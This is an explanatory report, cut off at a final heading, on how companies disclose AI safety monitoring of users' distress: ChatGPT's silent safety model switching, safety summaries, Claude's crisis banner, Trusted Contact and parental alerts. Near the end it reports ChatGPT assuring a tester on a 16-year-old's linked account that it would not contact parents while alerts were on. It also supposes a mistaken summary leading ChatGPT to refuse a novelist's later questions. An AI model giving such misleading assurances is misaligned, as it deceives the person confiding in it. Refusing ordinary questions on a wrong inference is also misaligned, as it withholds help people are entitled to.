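# Disclosure norms for AI systems that monitor users' emotional state for safety

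## What the systems detect, what they change and what a user could be told

Safety monitoring is the automated scanning of what a person writes, says or does for signs of distress or danger, to prevent harm. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude do this during ordinary conversations. A scan can lead to a more cautious reply, a helpline number, a review of the conversation by company staff, or a message to a relative or the police. Disclosure norms are the legal or customary rules about what a company tells users about this monitoring, when, and in how much detail. Crisis lines, therapists, employers and social media platforms have each had to develop their own.

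### From a message to a stored record

Ruth, a hypothetical user, writes to a chatbot late one evening that she can't see the point of going on. What happens next depends on the company. The sequence below combines steps that several companies have described, and a given product may not include all of them.

While the chatbot prepares its answer, a second program scores her message. This program is a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, in this case text that suggests suicidal thoughts and text that does not. A score above a set threshold produces a flag. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, describe the arrangement in Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where most of them work. A fast model first flags anything that might be relevant, so many of its flags are weak. A slower language model then checks those flags and discards the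 ones it does not confirm.

After a confirmed flag, Ash shows a banner with crisis resources and puts its chatbot into a "risk mitigation mode" for up to five turns, during which the system watches the chatbot's output more closely. Other products use safety routing, which sends a message to a different AI model when the system judges the message sensitive or the user distressed. Ruth will see a banner if one appears, but she may notice a change of mode or model only as a shift in tone.

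Detection does not always lead to a helpline message. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. A chatbot can also offer help when the classifier has detected nothing. In 20,000 Ash conversations, Stamatis and colleagues found 80 that the classifier had missed and that clinicians confirmed as involving suicide or self-injury. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. Ruth therefore can't tell from her screen which part of the system reacted to her, or whether any part did.

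A flagged conversation may then go to human review, where company staff read it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, describes reviewers who look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and relevant patterns of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules or refer it for closer investigation. OpenAI says it uses people for this step because automated systems can pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing intent.

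Reviewers can then decide whether to escalate, which means passing information about a user to someone outside the conversation. OpenAI may alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's, a contact chosen by an adult user, or the police. In the earlier *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI wrote that it might report imminent threats to others but was not then referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Similar software could therefore flag both Ruth and a user who threatens a neighbour, with quite different consequences.

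The last step is keeping a record. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs so that ChatGPT can consider them in later conversations. The company keeps them "only for a limited time" and uses them only for serious safety concerns. It did not state how long it keeps them, or whether users can read or correct them.

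### How a system infers risk

These systems most often analyse text. A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and it works best when the danger is explicit, which real distress often is not. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) points out that people may express distress indirectly, in metaphor, or deliberately obscure it because of stigma. Explicit words can also mislead. Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude conversations that flags possible suicidal thoughts as well as fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. The flag doesn't establish what the writer intends, so a novelist at work and a person in despair can see the same banner.

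A user's voice and face can give a system information that the user may not have meant to share. Software can measure pitch, pace and pauses, or movements around the eyes and mouth, and compare them with labelled recordings. EU law calls an AI system that infers emotions or intentions from such biometric data an "emotion recognition system". These signals are less direct evidence of emotion than text is. A flat, slow voice may come from depression, but also from a cold or a night without sleep.

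Patterns over time are the third source. Suppose that Ruth wrote a week ago, in a separate conversation, that her family would manage without her. Tonight's message looks more serious in light of that one. OpenAI built its safety summaries for cases like this, and reported that in its tests they improved performance on safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. That score is good but leaves room for mistakes, and a mistake in a summary can affect how the system interprets a later conversation.

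An inference about Ruth's state of mind differs from something she states. If she writes that she is thinking about suicide, she knows what she has revealed. If software concludes it from her tone, her pauses or an accumulation of small remarks, the company holds new information that she did not supply, may not know exists and can't dispute unless someone tells her. The distinction is imperfect, since even a plain statement may be a quotation or a dark joke. But a company has better grounds for repeating a user's words back to her than for announcing what it has concluded about her state of mind.

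### How many users show signs of risk

The most widely used figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October 2025. The company estimated that in a given week:

- 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent
- 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania
- 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

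The technology newsletter Platformer applied these rates to the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week and got 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added. OpenAI called the rates initial estimates that might change materially as its methods improved.

Later work still uses these figures. NPR based its own estimate of more than a million weekly users on the 2025 data in *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), published that September. The 0.15% figure also appears in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a November study of people with serious mental health problems who turn to chatbots. Figures for other companies are scarcer. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) had to assume that ChatGPT's rate held across the main platforms, and noted that Google had released no comparable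 data for Gemini by May 2026. Rates also vary with the product. Clinicians who read 600 randomly chosen conversations from Ash, a mental health app, found suicide or self-injury content in six, or 1%. The users in that sample had agreed to share their data for research.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Low prevalence creates a problem for any detector, which can be illustrated with hypothetical accuracy figures that do not describe a particular company's system. Suppose that 0.15% of one million users are at risk, and that a classifier correctly flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly does not flag 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

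| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 11,335 flagged users, 1,350 (about 12%) are at risk. The other 88% are false positives. In general, with prevalence p, sensitivity s and specificity c, the share of correct flags is sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)). The second term in the denominator dominates when p is small. For half of the flags to be correct at this prevalence, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 740 of the users who are not at risk, instead of one in 100.

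Published tests show the same effect. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter from their employer, the health technology company Verily, on 1,800 simulated messages. Sensitivity and specificity were both about 99%. Even so, they projected that only 56% of flags would be correct if 1% of messages involved a crisis, and 38% if 0.5% did. About nine in ten of their crisis messages stated the risk outright, which probably made the task easier than it would be with real messages. On a second set of messages, specificity fell to 86% and the projected share of correct flags at 1% prevalence fell to under 7%.

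Stamatis and colleagues found a similar result in real conversations. They audited Ash with a language model separate from its live classifier. The model flagged 11 of 600 randomly chosen conversations, and clinicians agreed with six. It missed no crises, but six cases are too few to estimate its miss rate precisely. In both studies, a flag counted as correct if clinicians saw a crisis in the text. Neither study tracked what happened to people afterwards, and Nelson and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians did only slightly better than chance at detecting psychiatric crises.

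A company can reduce false positives by accepting more missed cases. OpenAI's general moderation tool made one false flag in Verily's simulated set but caught only 42% of the crisis messages. OpenAI has acknowledged the trade-off, writing that to find a useful share of dangerous conversations "we have to tolerate some false positives". *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same logic beyond suicide, to flags for rare violence, and notes that major studies of the risk tools used before criminal trials rarely report what share of flags is correct at the threshold in use.

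In the illustrative case, a message telling users "you seem to be at risk" would be wrong for roughly seven of every eight people who received it. Some would not mind, but others might feel accused or wonder what the system had seen in them. The flag still raises the probability that a user is at risk from 0.15% to 12%, about eighty times, which is ample reason to offer a helpline number. It is a weak reason for telling users they seem to be at risk, and a weaker one for sending someone to their home.

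The wording of a notice can allow for this. Ruth's chatbot could tell her that her message sounded as if it might be about suicide, and that support is available if she wants it. That is fair to nearly everyone who receives it, including the novelist. The sample alert in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* is similarly cautious. It tells the chosen contact that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious concern, and warns that the system may have misread how the user feels.

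Human review can raise the share of correct flags before a company takes a serious step, but it means that staff read users' private conversations. If staff read every flagged conversation in the illustration, nearly nine in ten of the people affected would not be at risk. Those people also have an interest in knowing about the practice.

### What a company can disclose, and when

Five pieces of information are worth separating: that monitoring exists; what consequences it can have; the trigger details, meaning the specific words, signals or thresholds that set off an intervention; the inference about the individual user; and the action the company has taken. There are also three occasions for telling her. A standing notice comes before or apart from any particular event, on a sign-up screen or a policy page. An in-the-moment notice comes when the system has detected something and is acting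 on it. An after-the-fact notice comes once the intervention has taken place. For Ruth, the combinations look like this:

| | Standing notice | In-the-moment notice | After-the-fact notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of monitoring | Software scans chats for signs of danger | A reminder of this beside the helpline number | An explanation that a scan started the case |
| Possible consequences | A list: changed replies, human review, alerts to others | Staff may now read this chat | What may still follow, and how to object |
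| Trigger details | Broad topics, or exact signals and thresholds | Which message caused the flag | Which message or pattern led to the intervention |
| Individual inference | None exists yet | This message may be about suicide | What the reviewer concluded |
| Action taken | None yet | A different model is answering | Whom the company alerted, when, and what it keeps on record |

Of these rows, only the individual inference is an uncertain claim about the user. A company knows whether it scans conversations, what its policy allows and whether it has sent an alert. The arithmetic above is therefore a reason to word disclosures of individual inferences carefully, but it does not justify withholding the other information.

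Ruth could learn roughly what triggers the system from a general description, such as "explicit talk of suicide". Disclosing the exact signals could help someone avoid detection, though, and those details also go out of date. Stamatis and colleagues tightened the threshold of their audit between September and December 2025 because the first setting produced more false flags than their clinicians could review. Any description of the September threshold given to users would then have been inaccurate.

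### The conflict over disclosure

The case for disclosure rests on autonomy, privacy and trust, since users can decide what to confide only if they know who may read it and what those readers may do. The case against is that a notice may lead people to hide their distress for fear of what might follow, and may itself cause distress. On the second point, OpenAI's guidance in *Being someone's trusted contact* cites research that asking people whether they are suicidal does not increase suicidal thoughts, though a friend's question is different from an automated warning that strangers may read the chat. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman of 29 who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and who later died. A warning about alerts might stop someone in her position from confiding in the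 only place she speaks openly, but an alert sent without warning would break a confidence she believed she had.

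## Changed replies: ChatGPT's model switching and Claude's crisis banner

Changing the reply is the mildest step a company can take after its system flags a conversation, because no one outside the conversation learns anything and the user can keep typing. It is also the easiest step to take without telling the user. OpenAI sometimes switches the model behind ChatGPT when a conversation turns sensitive, and many users found out only when the replies began to sound different. Anthropic shows Claude's users a crisis banner and explains on a help page why it appears.

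### The dispute of September 2025

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it planned to send "some sensitive conversations", such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. ChatGPT's existing router, software that picks a model according to the conversation, would make the switch. Reasoning models work through a problem at greater length before answering, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI gave no start date beyond "soon" and did not mention whether users would see the switch.

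Later that month, people who had selected GPT-4o, an older model with a devoted following, complained that a different model was answering them. When OpenAI moved ChatGPT to GPT-5 that summer, some users said they had lost a boyfriend or girlfriend, according to heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics*, and the company made GPT-4o available again. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) dates the discovery of the switches to 27 September, when an X user published technical evidence of them. The data that ChatGPT's servers sent with the replies included the name of a model, "gpt-5-chat-safety", that OpenAI had not documented.

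Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied the next day in a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Turley wrote that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 built for such subjects. The switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

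Turley's phrase covers far more than acute distress, as the technology news site The Decoder pointed out. It did not contradict the announcement, which had offered acute distress only as an example, but a reader of the announcement would hardly have expected a fond remark to cause a switch. In 48 exchanges between one user and a chatbot persona, Lex found that affectionate messages and questions about the persona led to switches without any sign of distress. The system therefore reacted to some harmless messages, but a sample of one person's chats can't establish how often this happens or support Lex's conclusion that any emotional message would cause a switch.

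Accounts conflict about what users saw on screen. The Decoder wrote that users received no notification. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that it was "not particularly clear" when switches happened and that users could not turn them off. An undated complaint on OpenAI's community forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, describes a label that named GPT-5 as the model that had answered but gave no reason, while the menu still showed GPT-4o. Perhaps only some versions of the app had the label.

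| | Announced on 2 September | Visible in the chat | What users had to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| That switching happens | Yes, as a plan | No general notice reported | That it had begun |
| What sets it off | Signs of acute distress, as an example | Nothing | That the scope was wider |
| Which model answers | A reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking | A label, by one account | The safety model's name, from technical data |
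| Why it switched on this message | No | No | They could only guess |

OpenAI had therefore disclosed the practice before it began, and Lex's word "undisclosed" is accurate only for the details. But the company had not given users a reliable way to tell whether the practice affected a particular reply. Turley said ChatGPT would answer when asked, which helps only users who already suspect a switch. Someone describing a crisis is unlikely to stop and check the model.

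### What ChatGPT shows now

Within days, OpenAI changed which model received distressed messages. It reported in its *Model Release Notes* on 3 October 2025 that GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, now handled signs of distress as well as the reasoning model did. When users sent distressed messages to an older non-reasoning model or the automatic setting, ChatGPT would switch to GPT-5 Instant so that help arrived sooner. OpenAI repeated that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. Its withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 ended the original grievance, but the practice of switching models continued.

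The clearest recent statement is one sentence in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 14 September 2026. OpenAI was ending automatic switches from the Instant setting to longer reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers, and added that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". In mid-October, OpenAI's help page on choosing a model, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, included almost the same sentence. By late November, OpenAI had removed the whole paragraph on automatic switching, including that sentence. The removal could be tidying, and it isn't evidence that the switches have stopped.

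OpenAI does not describe, in any of these places, an on-screen notice that ChatGPT has switched models for safety reasons, such as during a conversation about suicide. On the same help page, it does promise to notify users when a safeguard against misuse temporarily restricts their account, and to show when a used-up message allowance will reset, if it has that information.

Asking ChatGPT which model is replying may still work. In a 2026 forum thread headed *Issue: Silent model downgrade*, a user who had requested one model received a reply that named a smaller one, and a technical panel confirmed it. That case did not involve safety, however, and the September and October notices do not repeat the promise that ChatGPT will identify the model.

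The other clue to a model switch, a shift in tone, may be getting harder to notice. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August 2026, it wanted the move from quick answers to deeper thinking to feel like extra effort from the same model, with no change in style. If safety switches become equally smooth, fewer people will feel that a colder, unfamiliar model has taken over, but fewer will also know that a switch has happened.

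### Safety summaries

A model switch affects one message at a time, but the safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 can carry a concern from one conversation into another. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries, which cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI has said it may explore similar methods for biological and cyber risks. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a summary, how much earlier conversation might matter and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. OpenAI did not announce the specific limits.

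Besides the 39% improvement in suicide and self-harm cases spread over several conversations, OpenAI reported a 52% improvement in cases of harm to others. Within a single long conversation, where the update trained the model to make better use of what the user had already written, the improvements were 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60% of cases, or from 60% to 90%. The test conversations were written to be difficult, so the figures do not measure how often the summaries help real users.

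The quality scores leave a similar gap. Summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. If the scale starts at 1, the accuracy average could mean that about two thirds of the summaries scored 4 and the rest scored 5, which would be reassuring. It could also mean that about five in six scored 5 and one in six scored 1, which would be much worse for the people whose summaries were wrong.

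Ruth can learn in general terms that the system exists. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* warns that after a user turns memory off, safety features may still draw on a small amount of context in rare and serious cases. Its *Memory in ChatGPT* gives the same warning about temporary chats, which stay out of a user's history. The wording appears to cover safety summaries, though neither page uses that name. It's also unclear whether a temporary chat can produce a new summary or can only be affected by an old one. OpenAI should clarify this, because people may choose a temporary chat to avoid leaving a trace.

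If ChatGPT has a safety summary about a user, she will probably not learn of it. OpenAI does not describe any notice about these summaries or any setting that displays them. By contrast, users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers for personalisation, correct it, or delete items. A "Sources" link under some replies shows which past chat or saved memory shaped the answer, although OpenAI cautions that it may not show every factor. OpenAI offers these tools for personalisation and describes safety uses as separate. Users can also request a copy of their data, but OpenAI does not explain whether the copy includes safety summaries.

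Under this arrangement, users can control a note that they like hiking, but OpenAI's documentation describes no way for them to control a note that they may be suicidal.

### Claude's banner

Claude's classifier flags fiction about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts. According to Anthropic's published protocol, a type of document that California law requires of some chatbot operators, the classifier also flags requests for advice on helping someone else in distress.

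The banner directs users to phone, text and chat helplines for their location. ThroughLine, which maintains a worldwide directory of helplines, supplies the list. The banner may also offer a safety plan from the nonprofit Koko, a short personal guide in which people note their warning signs, what helps them cope and whom they can contact.

Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* opens by explaining that the banner appears because the conversation touched on topics that may be related to emotional distress, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It attributes the banner to "a separate detection system", not to Claude. Users can dismiss the banner, and it will not return for about two hours. Using or ignoring the resources does not affect their accounts, and neither the helplines nor Koko receives their conversations. Anthropic admits that the banner will sometimes appear when nobody needs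 it, but says it prefers this to missing someone who does.

This explanation describes only the topic of the conversation, not the person, so it is accurate for the novelist, the worried friend and Ruth.

The disclosure still has limits. The promise about accounts covers the decision to use the resources, but Anthropic does not explain on the help page whether it stores the flag or whether staff may read the conversation. In the protocol, it mentions internal procedures for concerns raised in other ways, such as user reports, but does not describe what it may do about them. Anthropic also trains Claude to answer distressed people with more care and to point them towards human support, but it does not label the replies this training has shaped. It does publish the standing instructions that Claude receives before each conversation, which include guidance on sensitive topics.

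The banner alone doesn't show that Anthropic is open and OpenAI secretive, because a helpline number has to be visible to be useful, and ChatGPT shows crisis resources too. A change of model works just as well unseen, so users will notice it only if the company decides to tell them. OpenAI could copy Anthropic's practice of providing a short explanation of why the change happened, which users can find when they want it.

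### The case for a silent change

The simplest defence of a safety switch is that it is ordinary quality control. The choice of model can matter greatly to someone in crisis. In Anthropic's tests on long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and the older Opus 4.1 in 56%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the October 2025 update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. Companies also adjust their products constantly without interrupting users to tell them. Early in 2026 OpenAI shortened the time one of its models spent thinking, partly by mistake, and explained this in its release notes.

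These results are a good reason to switch models but a much weaker reason to hide the switch. A general update reaches everyone, whereas safety routing responds to what the system infers from one person's message and can override the model that the menu still shows as selected. The comparison with quality control works best for people who use an automatic setting, since they have asked the software to choose, and worst for a subscriber who picked GPT-4o by name.

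A more practical worry is that notices would interrupt the user. OpenAI switches models message by message, so a pop-up for every change could repeatedly break up a painful conversation, and a person who has finally started to talk might stop. This is a reason to avoid clumsy notices, but many others would be less disruptive. The label in the forum complaint appeared with the reply, ChatGPT's "Sources" link stays closed until the user opens it, and Anthropic leaves about two hours between banners.

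Not telling users about a switch may also spare them a label that would usually be wrong and, when right, could hurt them. This is the best argument for silence, but it depends on users not noticing the switch. Those who notice look for the reason, and the one OpenAI had given in public was acute distress. Lex objected that this treated everyone whose messages were switched as a potential crisis case, including people who had only been affectionate. A neutral notice would avoid the problem by telling users what happened without diagnosing them: "A different model answered this message. ChatGPT sometimes does this on sensitive topics."

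### What users lose

Many of the complaints in September 2025 were about choice. Subscribers were paying for access to a particular model and objected to what one of them, quoted by Nield, called "silent overrides". Some wanted to be able to turn the switching off. That request is hard to grant because the people most attached to a warm and agreeable model may include some whom the safeguard is meant to protect. A subscription also does not guarantee permanent access to any one model, because OpenAI can withdraw it, as it did with GPT-4o.

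Being told the truth about which model is answering is a smaller request, and it does not weaken the safeguard. OpenAI's principles partly support it. The company's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the October 2026 revision, organises this guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another, human agency, includes strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

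These values clearly count against a model answering falsely when a user asks which model is active. It is less clear whether they oblige OpenAI to announce a switch that nobody has asked about, because a router is part of the product and the Spec is mainly about the conduct of models. The revision probably did not change this, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI could still apply these values to the whole product. Turley himself defended routing by citing the Model Spec as the standard that the switched answers were meant to meet.

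A change of model partway through a conversation could also feel like rejection. The forum complaint describes replies that became more filtered and emotionally flat. Ruth, having just admitted something she has told nobody, could take such a change as a sign that she had said too much. The evidence for this harm is thin, because it comes from people who noticed a switch and were annoyed enough to post about it. It can't show how someone at risk of suicide would react, or whether a notice would make the change less hurtful. Being told that a different model has taken over might also feel like rejection.

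*The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) reviews findings that distressed people are more likely to read neutral information as negative or as being about themselves, and find it harder to absorb new information. It argues that chatbots should therefore meet a higher standard of explanation for people in severe distress than for other users. Under this standard, people should be able to understand how a reply came about, know the fixed limits of the support on offer and what kinds of interaction trigger them, and have a way to object. Therapists typically cover much of this before a client discloses anything sensitive, whereas people often come to a chatbot for everyday tasks and only later begin to confide in it.

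Pendse and colleagues base their argument on earlier research and did not test notices themselves, and some of that research counts against their argument. A person who tends to read neutral information as negative may misread a careful label as well as an unexplained change of tone. They also warn that extra information can make a chatbot's output seem more authoritative than it deserves, and they cite a review which found that fewer than 1% of papers on explaining AI systems had tested the explanations on people. OpenAI would need to test a notice's wording with people who have been through a crisis before assuming that the notice helps.

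Users also cannot correct mistakes they are not told about. A single mistaken switch does little harm, because if the router misclassifies a line from a novel, the writer gets only one or two replies from a model she did not choose, and the next message may go back to the usual one. A safety summary can cause longer-lasting problems. If it records a character's despair as the writer's own, ChatGPT may then treat her later questions more cautiously, refuse some of them or steer her towards a helpline, without her knowing why.

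OpenAI could reasonably hesitate to show these notes to every user. A partner or parent who picks up an unlocked phone might read one, and a person in crisis might delete a warning that would have made the next reply safer. Those risks are good reasons to control access, for example by requiring another sign-in before the summary appears, and perhaps to let users dispute an entry without erasing it at once. But they don't justify leaving users with no documented way to find out whether a summary exists.

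## Alerts to a chosen contact or a parent

An alert passes the company's suspicion to someone who knows the user, whereas a safety summary stays inside ChatGPT. OpenAI sends alerts to a contact chosen by an adult user, and both OpenAI and Meta send them to the parents of teenagers. OpenAI messages adult users before it contacts anyone, but neither company describes a similar message for teenagers.

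### How Trusted Contact works

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon introduce the feature, in *An update on our mental health-related work*, a post that also discussed the lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health. The rollout began on 7 May with *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). For Ruth, it would work like this:

1. Ruth opens her settings and names one adult, her sister. The feature stays off unless she does this.
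2. OpenAI sends her sister an invitation that explains the role. If her sister declines or does not accept within a week, Ruth can choose someone else.
3. Months later, automated monitoring flags a conversation in which Ruth may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger.
4. ChatGPT tells Ruth that OpenAI may notify her sister. It encourages her to get in touch with her sister herself and suggests ways to begin.
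5. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the conversation, usually, OpenAI hopes, in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers find a serious concern, OpenAI sends her sister a short message. It gives the general reason, asks her to check in and includes no chat details or transcript.

Ruth can change or remove her contact at any time, and her sister can withdraw. The feature is only available on personal accounts, so someone who confides in ChatGPT through an employer's or university's account can't use it.

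### The promise about human review

As of June 2026, OpenAI's help page for the feature included an unusual promise about step four. If Ruth does not receive the message, "the conversation will not be sent for human review" and her sister will not get an alert. Most monitoring notices describe only what might happen, but this one also lets Ruth draw a conclusion from not seeing a message.

The promise probably applies only to Trusted Contact. It appears in a description of that feature, and OpenAI separately reviews conversations that suggest violence and may report some of them to the police. Ruth could easily read the sentence as a guarantee that staff will never look at her chats without telling her. OpenAI could prevent this misunderstanding by adding "under this feature".

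The message gives Ruth some control over what happens next. She can call her sister first, so her sister hears the news from her rather than from a company. If the flagged passage came from her novel, she can explain that, although OpenAI does not state whether reviewers see anything she writes after the flag. She can also stop talking, which protects her privacy but could leave her alone at a bad moment. OpenAI has not published figures on how people respond to the message, so nobody outside the company can tell how often they call someone or close the app.

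Because the message comes before human review, it will also reach people the reviewers later decide not to worry about. With the illustrative classifier from earlier, which was right about only 12% of the users it flagged, most of these messages would go to people who were not at risk. The classifier should be right more often among people who sign up for Trusted Contact, since many will sign up because they expect to need it. If 1.5% of them were at risk instead of 0.15%, the same classifier would be right about 58% of those it flagged. Many warnings would still be mistaken, but a mistaken warning to Ruth does much less harm than a mistaken alert to her sister.

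OpenAI describes no message telling Ruth what the reviewers decided, so she could spend the evening wondering whether her sister knows. Notifying her afterward would settle this, with little risk of encouraging her to hide things during that conversation, because the reviewers would already have decided.

### Few users may know the feature exists

Advance consent is useful only if people learn about the choice before a crisis. When NPR tested this in September 2026, its reporter, her editor and several other ChatGPT users they asked had never received a notice about Trusted Contact. A producer then opened her first account on the phone app, and sign-up did not mention the feature. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested she was thinking of another app. It acknowledged the feature only after the reporter insisted it was part of ChatGPT.

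OpenAI explained that Trusted Contact did not yet work with voice conversations, which may account for part of the confusion. In typed conversations, the company said, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when someone shows suicidal thoughts and significant distress. The test was small and informal, but it points to a problem with timing. A person who first hears of the feature during a crisis has to choose someone, send an invitation and wait for an answer, so the feature may not help her during that crisis.

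OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" of Trusted Contact but gave no numbers, and it has not published how many alerts it has sent. Without those figures, outsiders cannot judge whether the feature reaches a meaningful share of the million or more people who discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week.

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, found the setup simple but thought it might be harder for someone very upset. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted that a chatbot's suggestion would persuade people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, since they often believe they are a burden. An invitation at sign-up would reach people when asking a friend feels less like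 imposing, though it would not remove the belief that they are a burden.

### What parents and teenagers learn

OpenAI launched alerts for parents on 29 September 2025, with *Introducing parental controls*. A parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts, as Fortune (2026) reported, and safety notifications are then on by default. The first alerts concerned self-harm. In July 2026, OpenAI began notifying parents when it bans a linked teenager for breaking its rules on violence, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. OpenAI says it does not intend these notices to cover fiction, gaming or general anger. Alerts about disordered eating followed in September.

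In July 2026, Meta began alerting parents when teenagers show signs of distress in conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), the alerts go to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, at first in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and are due to reach the rest of the world by the end of the year. Meta already alerted these parents when a teenager repeatedly searched Instagram for suicide or self-harm terms. It extended the search alerts to Facebook in late October, as Bell (2026) reported in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*.

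| | Trusted Contact (adults) | ChatGPT alerts to parents | Meta AI alerts to parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the alert | One adult the user chose | The linked parent or guardian | A parent using supervision tools |
| Subject | Suicide or self-harm | Self-harm, disordered eating, bans over violence | Suicide or self-harm |
| Human review first | Yes | Yes, though the process for bans may differ | Yes |
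| Message to the user beforehand | Yes | None described | None described |
| What the recipient learns | The general reason, no chat details | A brief description of the concern, no transcript | That the teenager may be at risk, with expert advice |

OpenAI describes its self-harm alerts as a response to serious concerns, while Meta alerts parents even when a teenager's intent is ambiguous and accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary. Larry Magid, who heads the online safety group ConnectSafely, argued for Meta's approach and thinks it protects teenagers' privacy while giving parents what they need. According to *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, Meta also lets parents view up to ten topics from the past week of a teenager's AI chats, whereas OpenAI does not give parents access to chat history.

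Teenagers can find out in advance that OpenAI may alert their parents, but the company has made this slightly less clear. In August 2026, OpenAI told teenagers directly in *Parental controls in ChatGPT* that linking accounts lets a parent receive safety notifications but does not give the parent access to their conversations. By late October, OpenAI had renamed the page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* and removed that sentence from the instructions for teenagers. The same facts remain on the page in text written for parents.

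What ChatGPT tells teenagers about alerts can be worse than telling them nothing. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports tests of the service by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the family media nonprofit Common Sense Media. On 17 September, ChatGPT told a tester using a 16-year-old's linked account that it was nonjudgmental and would not contact parents, although parental notifications were on. That may be literally true of the chatbot, since OpenAI sends the alerts, but a teenager would not draw that distinction. She might confide something because of that assurance, and OpenAI could alert her parents within the hour.

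Parents may also have a false impression. The Institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Testers used them to disclose suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour, but no alert arrived. Two older test accounts, used for weeks of conversations about mental health, produced four alerts. Two came three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message, and the other two came within an hour of testing on the subject. The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on the severity of what a teenager writes.

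OpenAI disputed this, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. The company replied that most of the tests may have finished before the parental controls became active, which can take hours. The Institute found that some accounts had been linked for more than the three hours OpenAI specified and others for less, but it did not publish how many were in each group. The older accounts also differed in other ways, including being on paid plans, so the test does not establish that history was the cause. OpenAI added the delay to its help page only after the Institute's tests, so a parent who linked accounts on the evening of a crisis would have had no reason to expect a delay.

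The Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the Institute receives some of its funding from industry, including makers of products it evaluates. The Institute also found that teenage mental health apps could respond much faster. In its tests, similar disclosures to those apps led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. A call is harder to miss than an email, but it leaves the teenager less time to prepare for the conversation that follows.

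### When home is the source of danger

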